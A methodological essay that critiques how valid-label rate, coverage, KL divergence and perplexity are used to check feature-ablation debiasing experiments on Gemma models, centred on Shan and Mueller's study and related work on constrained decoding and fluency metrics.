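That figure does answer a reasonable question, namely how often the model picks a permitted label when it gives a readable answer. But it needs a second figure beside it. Coverage is the share of requested answers that the parser could read, and the three quantities fit together simply:

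valid ÷ requested = coverage × (valid ÷ parsed)

In the example, coverage is 37.5% and validity is 100%. Reporting both shows readers that all the readable labels were valid but most of the list was missing or unreadable.

Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in a test in which models classify software weaknesses. The parser could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The test's scoring rule ignored the other 998, which gave an accuracy of 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Both scores are poor estimates of what the model could do, because it scored 70.9% under a standardised procedure with newly generated answers. Reporting the coverage (the share of answers the parser could read, here 0.2%) would have given readers reason to distrust both scores.

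Researchers disagree about how to count unreadable answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them from accuracy. Its parser succeeded on 98.7% of 500 responses checked by hand, and the failures included contradictory answers and endless repetition. The paper calls these "genuine model issues", which seems to be a reason to count them against the model. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong because they partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. This is the better default for a check on damage after an intervention, since contradictions and endless repetition are damage the check should catch.

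Averaging raises a similar problem. Shan and Mueller calculate a rate for each prompt and then average the rates. Suppose the parser reads eight lines from one output, four of them valid, and a single valid line from another. The rates are 50% and 100%, so the average is 75%. Pooling the lines gives 5 valid out of 9, or 56%, and dividing the 5 valid lines by the 16 requested answers gives 31%. An output with no readable lines has no rate, so the researcher must either drop it, which hides the worst failures, or score it as zero.

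Extra lines can also distort the count. A model that loops on "editor - White" may produce twenty valid pairs for one occupation and none for the other seven. The program should therefore count at most one answer for each requested item.

### The model that reversed the format

When Shan and Mueller gave Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of their two Gemma models, the label-first version of their prompt, the parser rejected almost every answer. They report that the model ignored the requested order and always wrote the word first, as in "Ming - Asian". They counted these answers as wrong when calculating accuracy and as missing when calculating the share of each label. This left no labels for the occupations, so the KL divergence was undefined.

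The valid-label rate would depend on how the parser handles the line. If it takes the text before the dash as the label, the label is "Ming", which isn't a permitted race, and the rate is 0%. If it rejects the line, the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

This failure is evidence about the model's ability to follow a formatting instruction, but very weak evidence about its knowledge. When instructed to give the word first, the same model gave the recorded race for 61.8% of names and the recorded gender for 80.8%. With the order reversed, its reported accuracy fell to between 12% and 16% for the four races and about 37% for the two genders, well below the 25% and 50% expected from random guessing among the permitted labels. A model that had only lost its knowledge of names should do about as well as guessing, so the lower scores suggest that the scoring program was rejecting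 answers.

The scores also don't quite fit the description. If the model had reversed every answer and every reversed answer counted as wrong, its accuracy on names would have been zero, so it presumably wrote some answers in the requested order. If it was as accurate on those answers as it was in the other format, about 46% of its gender answers and 22% of its race answers were readable. This is a guess, and only a reported coverage figure could settle it.

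A parser could easily accept either order, because the first names in the dataset are easy to tell apart from the labels. Researchers could then check whether the recovered labels were correct. They should count these separately from properly formatted answers, though, because a name written first can influence the model's choice of label. If an intervention caused the reversal in a model that had previously followed the format, that would also be a side effect worth reporting, even if every recovered label were correct.

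### How dropped answers can imitate less bias

Removing invalid answers is most dangerous when the researcher is measuring bias, because the answers that remain may be a skewed sample. Take a model that gives 100 answers, 80 of them "Male" and 20 "Female". The KL divergence from an even split is

0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.193

After an intervention, 40 of the "Male" answers become "Unknown" and the researcher drops them. The remaining 40 "Male" and 20 "Female" answers have a divergence of 0.057. That is a 71% "bias reduction", although none of the remaining answers has changed.

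The fall in the valid-label rate to 60% is a warning here, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the missing answers caused the improvement. If the 40 missing answers had been 32 "Male" and 8 "Female", the proportions would have stayed at 80 to 20 and the divergence at 0.193.

A better test compares only the items that had valid answers both before and after the intervention. In the example, the divergence for these 60 items is 0.057 both times, so the apparent improvement disappears. Researchers can also calculate the divergence under different assumptions about the 40 missing answers. If all 40 were "Male", the divergence would be 0.193, and if 10 were "Male" and 30 "Female", it would be zero, so the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to the complete removal of the bias.

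Dropping invalid answers can also make a model look more biased, because smaller samples tend to be more uneven by chance. In Shan and Mueller's experiment, each occupation appears eight times. With eight answers per occupation, a model that picked among the four races at random would have an average divergence of 0.22. If three of the eight answers were invalid, the average would rise to 0.37, even though the model was still choosing at random. A change in coverage or validity can therefore cause an error in either direction.

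### Error margins for answers that share a prompt

The valid-label rate is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Each of Shan and Mueller's profession tasks has 41 prompts of eight occupations, which makes 328 answers. At a rate of 74%, close to the lowest task average they report, the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of

√(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 328) = 0.024

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 5 percentage points.

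The formula assumes that answers are independent, but those in the same list are unlikely to be, since a model that has written "Unknown" on the first three lines will probably write it on the fourth. For prompts with k answers each and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With eight answers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.1 and the margin is about 10 points. If the answers in each list always succeed or fail together, the margin is about 13 points, because the 328 answers carry no more information than 41.

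*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that estimates these correlations from the data. The correction raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H and tripled it on DROP, two tests that ask several questions about each passage.

A shortcut is to average the results within each group and treat those averages as the sample. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests how models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, does this with 42 symptom groups. The paper calls the method conservative because it supposedly assumes that all answers in a group are perfectly correlated, but the method makes no such assumption when the groups are the same size. If the answers within a group vary independently, the group averages will be close together and the margin will be small. For 41 prompts with eight answers each, the shortcut and Miller's formula differ by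 only about 1%.

Grouping by prompt may still leave the margin too narrow, because each occupation appears in eight different prompts. If the model fails to give a valid label for "sewer" in one prompt, it may fail in the other seven too. A cautious researcher could repeat the calculation with the answers grouped by occupation and report the wider margin.

To measure a change after an intervention, Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question rather than comparing two separate averages. If the valid-label rates before and after each have a margin of error of 10 points, and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the change is 10 points. It would be 14 points if the researcher treated the two runs as unrelated.

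The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't help when every answer is valid, because it gives a margin of zero. If all 328 answers are valid, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.9% if the answers are independent, or 7% if whole lists fail together.

### Reading probabilities instead of text

One way to avoid parsing is to choose the label whose first token has the highest probability under the model at the position where the label should appear. This was sensible for older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models like GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often impossible to interpret.

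Reading a model's answer from its token probabilities has well-known problems. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman and colleagues described how different wordings compete for probability. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "PARIS", as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) illustrates, so a less likely answer with only one spelling can score higher. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, and found that the scores heavily misrepresented the text. For example, the reply "A possible answer could be C" begins with "A", as *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out.

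Newer models still score differently depending on whether their written answers or their probabilities are used. On one test in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% from its written answers and 86.6% from its probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. On another test, Qwen3.6 scored higher from its probabilities, so no fixed correction would convert one score to the other.

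*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight ways of getting models to answer political surveys, using 32 million simulated responses. Methods based on token probabilities were more likely to produce invalid answers, especially with reasoning models, and were less stable. When the researchers reworded or reordered the options, the largest models' answers had an agreement score (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.27 if they were taken from first-token probabilities and 0.74 if the software restricted the written answer to the permitted choices.

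A related measure is the total probability of all the permitted labels. It shows whether the model was about to write a label at all, which can't be seen by comparing the labels with each other. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many readers out of 100 would answer it correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, a small Qwen model put almost all its probability on "A" because it had started to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together had a probability of about five in a trillion, but a program that compared only those five would still have produced a normal-looking forecast.

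Across three Qwen models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right, scoring 0.49 on a ranking measure where chance is 0.5. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the total probability of the permitted numbers rose, and the ranking score rose to 0.62.

A low total is a reason to investigate, but comparing the labels can still be informative. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also tested asking a model whether its own answer is true. The words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, yet comparing the two gave ranking scores of 0.66 and 0.86 on two sets of questions. A high total doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that listing the options in the prompt raised their total probability substantially but made some models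 much less accurate.

For intervention studies, the total probability of the permitted labels has one advantage over valid-label rate: it can show damage before the written labels change. A model that always writes its most likely token keeps writing the same label until another token becomes more likely. If an intervention cuts the probability of "White" from 0.95 to 0.55 and gives the difference to tokens outside the permitted set, the valid-label rate stays the same but the total falls sharply.

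### Forcing a valid label

Constrained decoding makes invalid labels impossible. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, then divides the probability of each allowed token by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, so that the new probabilities add to one.

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding harms the answers. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't lower the probability of sampling the correct answer, provided that the prompt, format and prior reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. Under these conditions, the constraint divides that probability by a number no greater than one, which can't reduce it. In their experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format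 were the same. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that forcing output into a fixed structure raised validity from 61.5% to 100% across three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In a calendar task, one model produced valid entries every time without the constraint, and 91.5% of them were correct, compared with only 48.0% with the constraint. In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting, and the model produced a valid entry for 180 minutes.

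The proof doesn't rule out such losses, because it treats the correct answer as one exact string. A model may be more likely to write that answer in a form the constraint forbids. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives the example of a number written with a comma. The software blocks the comma, and the model may then continue to a different number, such as 890000. The proof also concerns sampled answers, and doesn't show that the single most likely answer will stay correct. Ray's results don't establish which of these explanations applies, and one of the three models became more accurate under the constraint.

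Either way, constrained decoding makes valid-label rate useless as a check, since the result is 100% however badly the intervention has damaged the model. It can also produce the same false improvement as dropping invalid answers. Suppose a model gives "Male" a probability of 0.72, "Female" 0.18 and everything else 0.10. Under the constraint, it writes "Male" 80% of the time. An intervention then reduces the probability of each label to 0.02. The constrained answers become an even split with a KL divergence of zero, although without the constraint the model would write something else 96% of the time. Researchers who need constrained decoding can still detect this by recording Z, the total probability of the valid labels, before the software rescales the probabilities. In this example, Z falls from 0.90 to 0.04.

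## A feature-ablation experiment that used both checks

Shan and Mueller let their model write freely, so it could produce invalid labels, stray punctuation or half a list, which gave both checks something to detect. They wanted to know whether a model can lose its stereotypes about who does which job and still recognise race and gender from people's names, which a translation or search system may need to do. They concluded that it can, if researchers choose the features to remove by a method that suits the stereotype. The study came out in December 2025, and EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, published it in March 2026. The abstract in the EACL version still says that debiasing is possible "without compromising core model capabilities", which is hard to accept for some of the ablations given their perplexity figures.

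### The design

The main experiments tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters, on five tasks named after the label and the item: Race-Name, Gender-Name, Race-Profession, Gender-Profession and Education-Profession. Each name task used 400 names four times each, in 200 lists of eight. Each profession task used 41 occupations eight times each, in 41 lists of eight. The five tasks had 523 prompts in total.

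The score for names is accuracy. For the race and gender of occupations, it is KL divergence from an even split. For education, it is KL divergence from the qualifications of workers in each occupation, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The divergences appear to be in bits (base-2 logarithms), whereas the earlier examples used natural logarithms. Shan and Mueller also report each score as a share of its maximum. The race score of 0.910 becomes 0.455, so the maximum must be 2, the base-2 logarithm of four. An occupation that gets "White" all eight times scores 2 bits, and one that gets "Male" all eight times scores 1 bit.

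They chose features in four ways. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the label the model writes. Correlation picks features whose activity varies with a label, whether or not they affect the answer. The other two sets are the features on both lists (intersection) and those left after removing the overlap (non-overlap). Most results for non-overlap are almost identical to those for attribution, so the two sets probably share most of their features.

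The ablation set the top 100 features to zero in every other layer. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so this removed up to about 2,100 features. In most layers the top 100 held 75–85% of the total attribution, and the next 100 would typically have added only 5–10%. The experimenters could choose features on one task and measure the effect on another, for instance by using names to find race features and then looking at the labels for occupations.

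### What happened to the stereotypes

Each cell below gives the accuracy on names, then the divergence for occupations, for the prompts that ask for the label after the item.

| Features chosen on | No ablation | Attribution | Correlation | Intersection | Non-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-Name | 94.9% / 0.910 | 92.9% / 0.599 | 95.2% / 1.125 | 95.1% / 1.784 | 93.1% / 0.615 |
| Race-Profession | 94.9% / 0.910 | 94.3% / 0.700 | 81.1% / 1.011 | 94.6% / 0.911 | 94.5% / 0.653 |
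| Gender-Name | 87.3% / 0.686 | 88.0% / 0.644 | 87.5% / 0.656 | 87.5% / 0.688 | 88.1% / 0.638 |
| Gender-Profession | 87.3% / 0.686 | 87.3% / 0.662 | 87.6% / 0.690 | 87.5% / 0.693 | 87.3% / 0.663 |

The best result for race came from removing the features selected by attribution on names. This cut the divergence for occupations by 34%, and the model got about 32 more of the 1,600 name labels wrong. The real improvement may be larger, because with only eight answers per occupation, a model that chose races at random would still average about 0.32 bits. The ablation removed roughly half of the divergence above that level.

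The effect varied by occupation. Divergence fell by more than 1 bit for engineer, sheriff and cashier, but rose by 0.36 bits for janitor and 0.16 bits for counselor. Shan and Mueller interpret these increases as "compensatory biases".

However, one or two changed answers would be enough to produce rises this large. If one answer changed, taking the split of the eight answers for counselor from 3–2–2–1 to 4–2–1–1, the divergence would rise by exactly the reported 0.16. Two changed answers can produce the figure for janitor.

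The gender result is weaker still. Attribution features from Gender-Name lowered the divergence by 6.1%, and nearly every occupation stayed the same. Shan and Mueller name three exceptions: CEO and supervisor, which fell by 0.54 bits each, and cook, which fell by 0.59. Changing one answer when all eight are "Male" lowers the divergence by 0.54 bits, and changing one when all seven are "Male" lowers it by 0.59. Averaged over 41 occupations, the three drops come to 0.041 bits, compared with a total reported fall of 0.042. Three changed answers out of 328 would therefore account for the 6.1%.

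### Perplexity and validity after ablation

A list of entries like "cook - Black" follows one template and uses a handful of labels. Its format can become untidy, or its labels can fall outside the permitted set. Shan and Mueller argue that an ordinary fluency score would not distinguish these problems, so they used perplexity to check the format and valid-label rate to check the labels. They used GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity over each complete output, including any stray symbols.

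The top four rows of the table group the results by ablation type, and the other five group them by task. The perplexity figures are changes from the unablated model.

| | Label last: perplexity | Label last: valid | Label first: perplexity | Label first: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +29.99% | 92.5% | −11.14% | 95.6% |
| Non-overlap | +29.16% | 93.6% | −3.23% | 95.3% |
| Correlation | +4.06% | 95.6% | +0.22% | 99.6% |
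| Intersection | −0.39% | 92.4% | +7.33% | 99.7% |
| Race-Name | −6.43% | 93.4% | −26.86% | 96% |
| Race-Profession | +1.81% | 73.6% | −24.60% | 96% |
| Gender-Name | +24.27% | 98.8% | +25.41% | 100% |
| Gender-Profession | +36.15% | 98.1% | +30.49% | 100% |
| Education-Profession | +18.2% | 95.9% | −12.31% | 94% |

When the label came last, attribution gave the best race and gender results but also the largest rise in perplexity. Shan and Mueller say this is because attribution finds features that strongly influence the output and also serve other functions. The 30% average covers a wide range, with 3.4% on Race-Name, 31.0% on Education-Profession and 70.5% on Gender-Profession.

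The Race-Profession results don't establish whether perplexity missed damage from the ablation. Perplexity rose by less than 2%, and more than a quarter of the labels were invalid after ablation, but the tables give no valid-label rate for the model before ablation. A model trained to be careful about race might already have answered "Unknown" for many occupations. If it did so 26% of the time both before and after, neither check would indicate damage.

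Some other results support this. When the label came first, 96% of the Race-Profession labels were valid, so the low rate may have more to do with the prompt than with ablation. Shan and Mueller also report the share of occupations whose number of answers changed by more than a quarter. Every occupation appears eight times in the prompts, so the number can change only when answers drop out or come back. The share was 2.0–2.4% under attribution and non-overlap. If the count leaves out invalid labels, those ablations can hardly have caused a failure rate of 26%. The share was 16.1% under correlation and 21.0% under intersection, so those ablations may have caused part of it.

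Gender-Profession shows the opposite pattern, with 98.1% valid labels and a 36% rise in perplexity. Under attribution, perplexity rose by 70.5%, but the divergence fell only from 0.686 to 0.662, roughly what two or three changed answers would produce. Unless larger label changes cancelled out, most of the extra perplexity must have come from the text around the labels, which fits the idea that the ablation made the format untidy with little effect on the labels.

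Shan and Mueller also say that the model still produces readable labels but "with reduced confidence". The scores don't show reduced confidence, because they came from GPT-2, and Gemma may have assigned a high probability to every stray dash it produced. Measuring Gemma's confidence would require the probabilities that Gemma itself assigned to the labels.

The features may help explain why the format suffered. Among those with the highest attribution on the name tasks, two respond to code and programming syntax, and others respond to numbers, dates and technical prose. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with demographic groups. A simpler possibility is that these features help the model write the required format, which resembles code in having a fixed separator and one pair per line. If so, removing them would add noise to the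 list regardless of any effect on the stereotypes.

Shan and Mueller averaged perplexity over "all valid samples" but don't define the phrase where they use it. If outputs without readable labels were excluded, the figures omit the worst failures. A few extreme outputs can also dominate a mean, and the tables omit the medians that the researchers calculated. The label-last rows grouped by ablation type average 15.7% for perplexity and 93.5% for validity, but those grouped by task average 14.8% and 92.0%, so the two sets of rows can't both be plain averages over the same twenty combinations.

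The fluency appendix also contains an error in its summary of the trade-off. It compares Race-Name attribution, which reduced bias by 34.2%, raised perplexity by 3.4% and had a valid-label rate of 93.4%, with Gender-Profession attribution, listed as reducing bias by 6.1% and raising perplexity by 70.5%. In the results table, 6.1% is the bias reduction for Gender-Name, and the reduction for Gender-Profession is only 3.5%, so its trade-off was worse than the appendix's figures suggest.

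The favourable half of the comparison is also uncertain. The 34.2% is a change in the labels for occupations, but the row's title suggests that the perplexity and validity figures describe the name task. If so, they don't describe the output in which the bias fell. The row for race labels on occupations has a valid-label rate of 73.6%.

### The collapse onto "Bachelor"

For education, the attribution-based ablation increased the divergence from the real figures by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969. Before the ablation, the model gave teachers a Bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a Master's 25% of the time; afterwards, it always gave them a Bachelor's. Counselors went from 75% Master's to 86% Bachelor's and 14% High school, and developers also ended up with only Bachelor's degrees. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse" and think the model fell back on the most common education level in its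 training data.

A collapse to one label raises the divergence more in some occupations than in others. If a model always gives the same label, and a share q of workers have that qualification, the divergence is log₂(1/q). Always answering "Bachelor" gives a divergence of 1.3 bits in an occupation where 40% of workers have a Bachelor's degree, and 4.3 bits where 5% do. The measure detects the collapse because it is calculated against the qualifications of real workers.

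Valid-label rate has no such comparison. On average, 95.9% of education answers were valid. Shan and Mueller don't give the rate for attribution alone, but if 95.9% is an unweighted average over the four ablation types, the rate for attribution was at least about 84%, because none of the other three can exceed 100%.

Perplexity rose by 31.0% here, even though repeated labels tend to lower it, presumably because untidy formatting outweighed the repetition. But the rise was less than half of the 70.5% on Gender-Profession, where the labels had hardly changed. A researcher who rejected any ablation that raised perplexity by more than 50% would have discarded the gender ablation and kept the one that made the model give every teacher the same degree.

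Ablating correlation features had the opposite effect on education, lowering the divergence by 30.7%, the best result for this task. Some individual answers still got worse, although they were all valid labels. Before the ablation, the model gave lawyers a doctorate in every answer. Afterwards it did so in only 43%, with 29% each for Master's and Bachelor's, although American lawyers normally need a doctoral-level law degree. The main text says that lawyers' answers became more concentrated on the doctorate, but the figures in the appendix show the reverse. Teachers received "High school" 12% of the time.

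The education divergence also rose when the ablation targeted a different task. Ablating the Gender-Profession attribution features reduced gender bias by 3.5% but raised the education divergence by 34%. Ablating the non-overlap features from Race-Profession raised it by 73%. A researcher who ran the checks only on the gender or race task could not detect these increases.

### The control on names

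The name tasks were useful as a control when Shan and Mueller ablated the correlation features from Race-Profession. Accuracy on the race of names fell from 94.9% to 81.1%, about 220 more wrong labels out of 1,600, and the bias for occupations rose by 11%. The two checks' averages for each ablation type would not lead a reader to single out correlation as the method that damages name recognition. Correlation had the highest average valid-label rate of the four methods, at 95.6%, and raised perplexity by only 4% on average. These averages cover several tasks, so the figures for this particular ablation could be worse.

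The high valid-label rate for correlation also seems hard to reconcile with the finding that 16.1% of occupations gained or lost more than a quarter of their answers. Low coverage could explain this, because if whole lines went missing or became unreadable, the count for an occupation would fall while the valid-label rate stayed high.

Accuracy on names can also fail to reveal a problem. When Shan and Mueller ablated the intersection features from Race-Name, accuracy on names rose slightly to 95.1%. Across all tasks, ablating intersection features left perplexity almost unchanged and 92.4% of labels valid, and Shan and Mueller write in the fluency appendix that it preserves generation quality. Only the measurement on occupations revealed the problem, with race divergence nearly doubling to 1.784 bits out of a possible 2. Divergence would reach that level if the model gave about 60% of occupations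 the same race all eight times and gave each of the rest the same race seven times out of eight. Invalid answers may have contributed, because an occupation with only one valid answer also scores 2 bits.

### Writing the label first

Shan and Mueller repeated the experiment with the label before the item. The smaller Gemma model couldn't follow this format, but the 9-billion-parameter one could, and it gave the recorded race for about 88% of names.

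Every race ablation substantially lowered accuracy on names, and racial bias rose instead of falling. Perplexity fell by 27% on Race-Name and 25% on Race-Profession, and 96% of the labels were valid on both. A researcher who checked only for a rise in perplexity or a fall in validity would have missed these problems.

For attribution on Race-Name, perplexity fell by 49.8%. Shan and Mueller say that the ablation eliminated uncertainty from label-first generation, which again treats GPT-2's perplexity as a measure of Gemma's uncertainty. More repetitive labels would lower perplexity and could also raise the measured bias, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall. Halving perplexity lowers the average surprisal per token by about 0.69 nats. By the dilution formula, if one token in six is a label, the surprisal of each label would have to fall by about 4 nats to produce that change alone.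 Cleaner formatting, longer repetitive outputs or the loss of a few extreme scores could all have contributed, and identifying which did would require examining the outputs.

The rise in bias is less alarming than it first seems, because the model's labels for occupations were already about as even as chance would make them. Before any ablation, the label-first race divergence was 0.148 of the maximum, or about 0.30 bits, and random choice would give about 0.32. An ablation could therefore remove almost no bias but could add a lot. A model can produce such an even split by cycling through the four labels in the order of the prompt, regardless of the occupations. The loss of accuracy on names is better evidence of damage because it is harder to explain by other means.

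For gender, by contrast, perplexity rose by 25% on names and 30% on occupations, and every label was valid. Attribution and correlation reduced gender bias but also accuracy on names, while non-overlap best balanced lower bias with accuracy. Shan and Mueller conclude that researchers have to identify features separately for each prompt format.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* makes this dependence on format less surprising. It removed single features from the smaller Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few features pushed the output in a consistent direction. Features that help with operations set by the prompt, such as copying a pattern or applying a rule, had especially inconsistent effects. Writing labels in a prescribed order is also an operation set by the prompt.

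### Missing comparisons and later work

The results tables compare four ways of choosing features but don't include features chosen at random, so removing any 2,000 features might have produced some of the same changes.

A further test used Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the "gotcha" cases, the pronoun conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation. Ablating attribution features from Gender-Profession raised accuracy on the gotcha cases from 69.6% to 79.6%, about 24 more correct answers, while accuracy on the other sentences hardly changed. This is good evidence, from a task with right answers, that the model relied less on stereotypes.

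This result is much weaker evidence for attribution as a method. Accuracy on the gotcha cases also rose to 78.9% with non-overlap, 78.6% with correlation and 78.3% with intersection. The best and worst methods differ by three sentences. Yet ablating the intersection features had slightly increased gender bias on the labelling task. Something common to all four ablations may have produced most of the gain, and ablating random features would be the obvious test.

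The autoencoder's reconstruction error is one possible cause of a change in output quality, if the experimenters didn't correct for it. A study could separate this error's effect from the ablation's by reporting perplexity and valid-label rate for the original model, the model with reconstructed activations, and the model with features ablated.

The results on other models offer limited support. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating features chosen by attribution reduced gender bias by about 24%, but the starting divergence was only 0.115 bits, and choosing randomly between two labels would give about 0.10. The reduction in racial bias shrank to between 2.5% and 3.9%. Answers about education collapsed onto "Bachelor" again, which suggests that the collapse isn't specific to one model. Shan and Mueller couldn't run the ablations on Llama models because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores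 that were zero or too low to use.

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) picked stereotype-related features that responded differently to a stereotyped answer and a control answer. They removed these features one at a time from three models, including Gemma-2-9B, and measured bias on SHADES, a multilingual collection of stereotypes. Removing a feature could increase or reduce bias. For disability, it increased bias by an average of 0.280 in Llama with one set of autoencoders and reduced it by an average of 0.090 in Gemma. No feature in any of the models had a stable effect across social categories.

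In Gemma, 58% of the ablations reduced bias, but the reduction was nominally significant in only 3.1% of the tests. If Tumurchuluun and colleagues used the customary two-sided 5% threshold, about 2.5% of tests would show such a reduction by chance. Removing one feature is a far smaller intervention than removing 2,100, so these results don't contradict the 34% reduction in race bias. They do suggest that a feature's link to a stereotype is poor evidence of what removing it will do.

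## Comparisons of perplexity with human and model judgements

Perplexity is used as a substitute for a reader's judgement of whether a text has gone wrong. Several research groups have compared it with ratings from people or LLM judges, and their results conflict. In a large study of steered models, perplexity had no correlation with judged fluency. In a study of rewritten prompts, a measure closely related to perplexity had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings. The results seem to differ mainly because the steered models often repeated the same text over and over, while the rewritten prompts mostly had other faults.

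### Perplexity and steered text

The zero comes from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, in which Iuri Macocco and colleagues compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. They tested three steering methods, prompting and a short round of fine-tuning on four models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They used 60 concepts, such as carrots and gymnastics. For every combination, the model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens to vague prompts such as "Describe a place."

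An OLMo2 model with 32 billion parameters rated the fluency of each continuation from 0 to 2, and a 13-billion-parameter version computed perplexity. To check the ratings, the researchers scored about 1,200 continuations without knowing which method had produced them. The model gave the same fluency score as the human in 1,004 cases and differed by two points in only 15. The kappa coefficient, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. The researchers agreed with each other more closely on 30 texts that they all scored, with an average kappa of 0.82, but that average also includes ratings other than fluency.

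Macocco and colleagues then averaged each measure over all the texts from each pairing of model and method, which gave 48 averages, including those for the unaltered models. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings match, was 0 between perplexity and judged fluency. It was 0.81 between judged fluency and type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words.

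Five of their examples show how perplexity can go wrong:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's finances and population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The text with the lowest perplexity is the only one a reader would reject. The question has high perplexity partly because it is short, so the scorer has little context for most of its words, and partly because carrots don't usually have a sound. Fine-tuned models also tended to have high perplexity for the harmless reason that they wrote ornate prose.

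Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues had encountered the same problem in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). They steered four models towards ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored each output's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

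Bhalla and colleagues checked the judge's scores in two ways. People rated 100 outputs from each model without knowing their source, and their ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.71 to 0.94. The r² values printed beside these correlations aren't their squares, so the exact figures are a little uncertain. The number of errors found by a rule-based grammar checker correlated with the judge's scores at −0.78 to −0.96. Perplexity didn't correspond to coherence, and Bhalla and colleagues set it aside, suspecting that repetitive text was scoring too well.

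They plot perplexity but don't report a correlation, so the size of the mismatch is hard to compare with the result from Macocco and colleagues. They used the same Llama model to judge coherence and compute perplexity, so the mismatch can't be due to the judge being more capable than the scorer. A model can apparently give repetitive text a low coherence rating when instructed to rate it, and still assign a very high probability to the next repetition.

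### The contrary evidence

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) studies methods that rewrite part of a prompt to change what a model predicts next. In one task, a story about a hiker ends with a gap, and the method has to edit an earlier sentence so that "injured" becomes more likely than "triumphant". One method produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which reads fine, but for a story about a politician's healthcare plan it produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache".

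Five annotators rated the fluency of 80 rewritten sentences from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between their average ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94. Negative cross-entropy ranks texts as perplexity does, except that higher is better. The annotators' averages were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.95 out of 1.

This result deserves a good deal of weight because it comes from comparing perplexity directly with human judgements, whereas the two steering studies compared it with a judge that people had checked. It also shows that perplexity has some relation to fluency.

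### Loops

In their main results, Graham and colleagues keep only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 (a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100), because lower values often indicate that a word is repeating. This rule would discard four of the five texts in the table above, the looping carrot text and three good ones, and keep only the question about the carrot's sound. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scorers, but it shows how differently perplexity is distributed in the two studies' texts.

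Graham and colleagues don't say whether the 80 rated sentences also came from this range. Even if they didn't, perplexity is best at detecting a typical failure of the rewriting method, which swaps tokens one at a time and can produce a string of words that don't belong together.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, collected ratings from 146 crowdworkers on 100 texts to which a model had assigned very different probabilities. The average rating rose with the text's probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. Their main experiment used 30-token continuations, and at that length the turning point is 1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7.

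Their 30-token examples fit the same pattern. Two reasonable continuations have perplexities of about 12 and 18, two repetitive loops have about 1.6 and 2.2, and a string of garbled names has more than 2,000. Lower perplexity tends to mean better text above the turning point and worse text below it.

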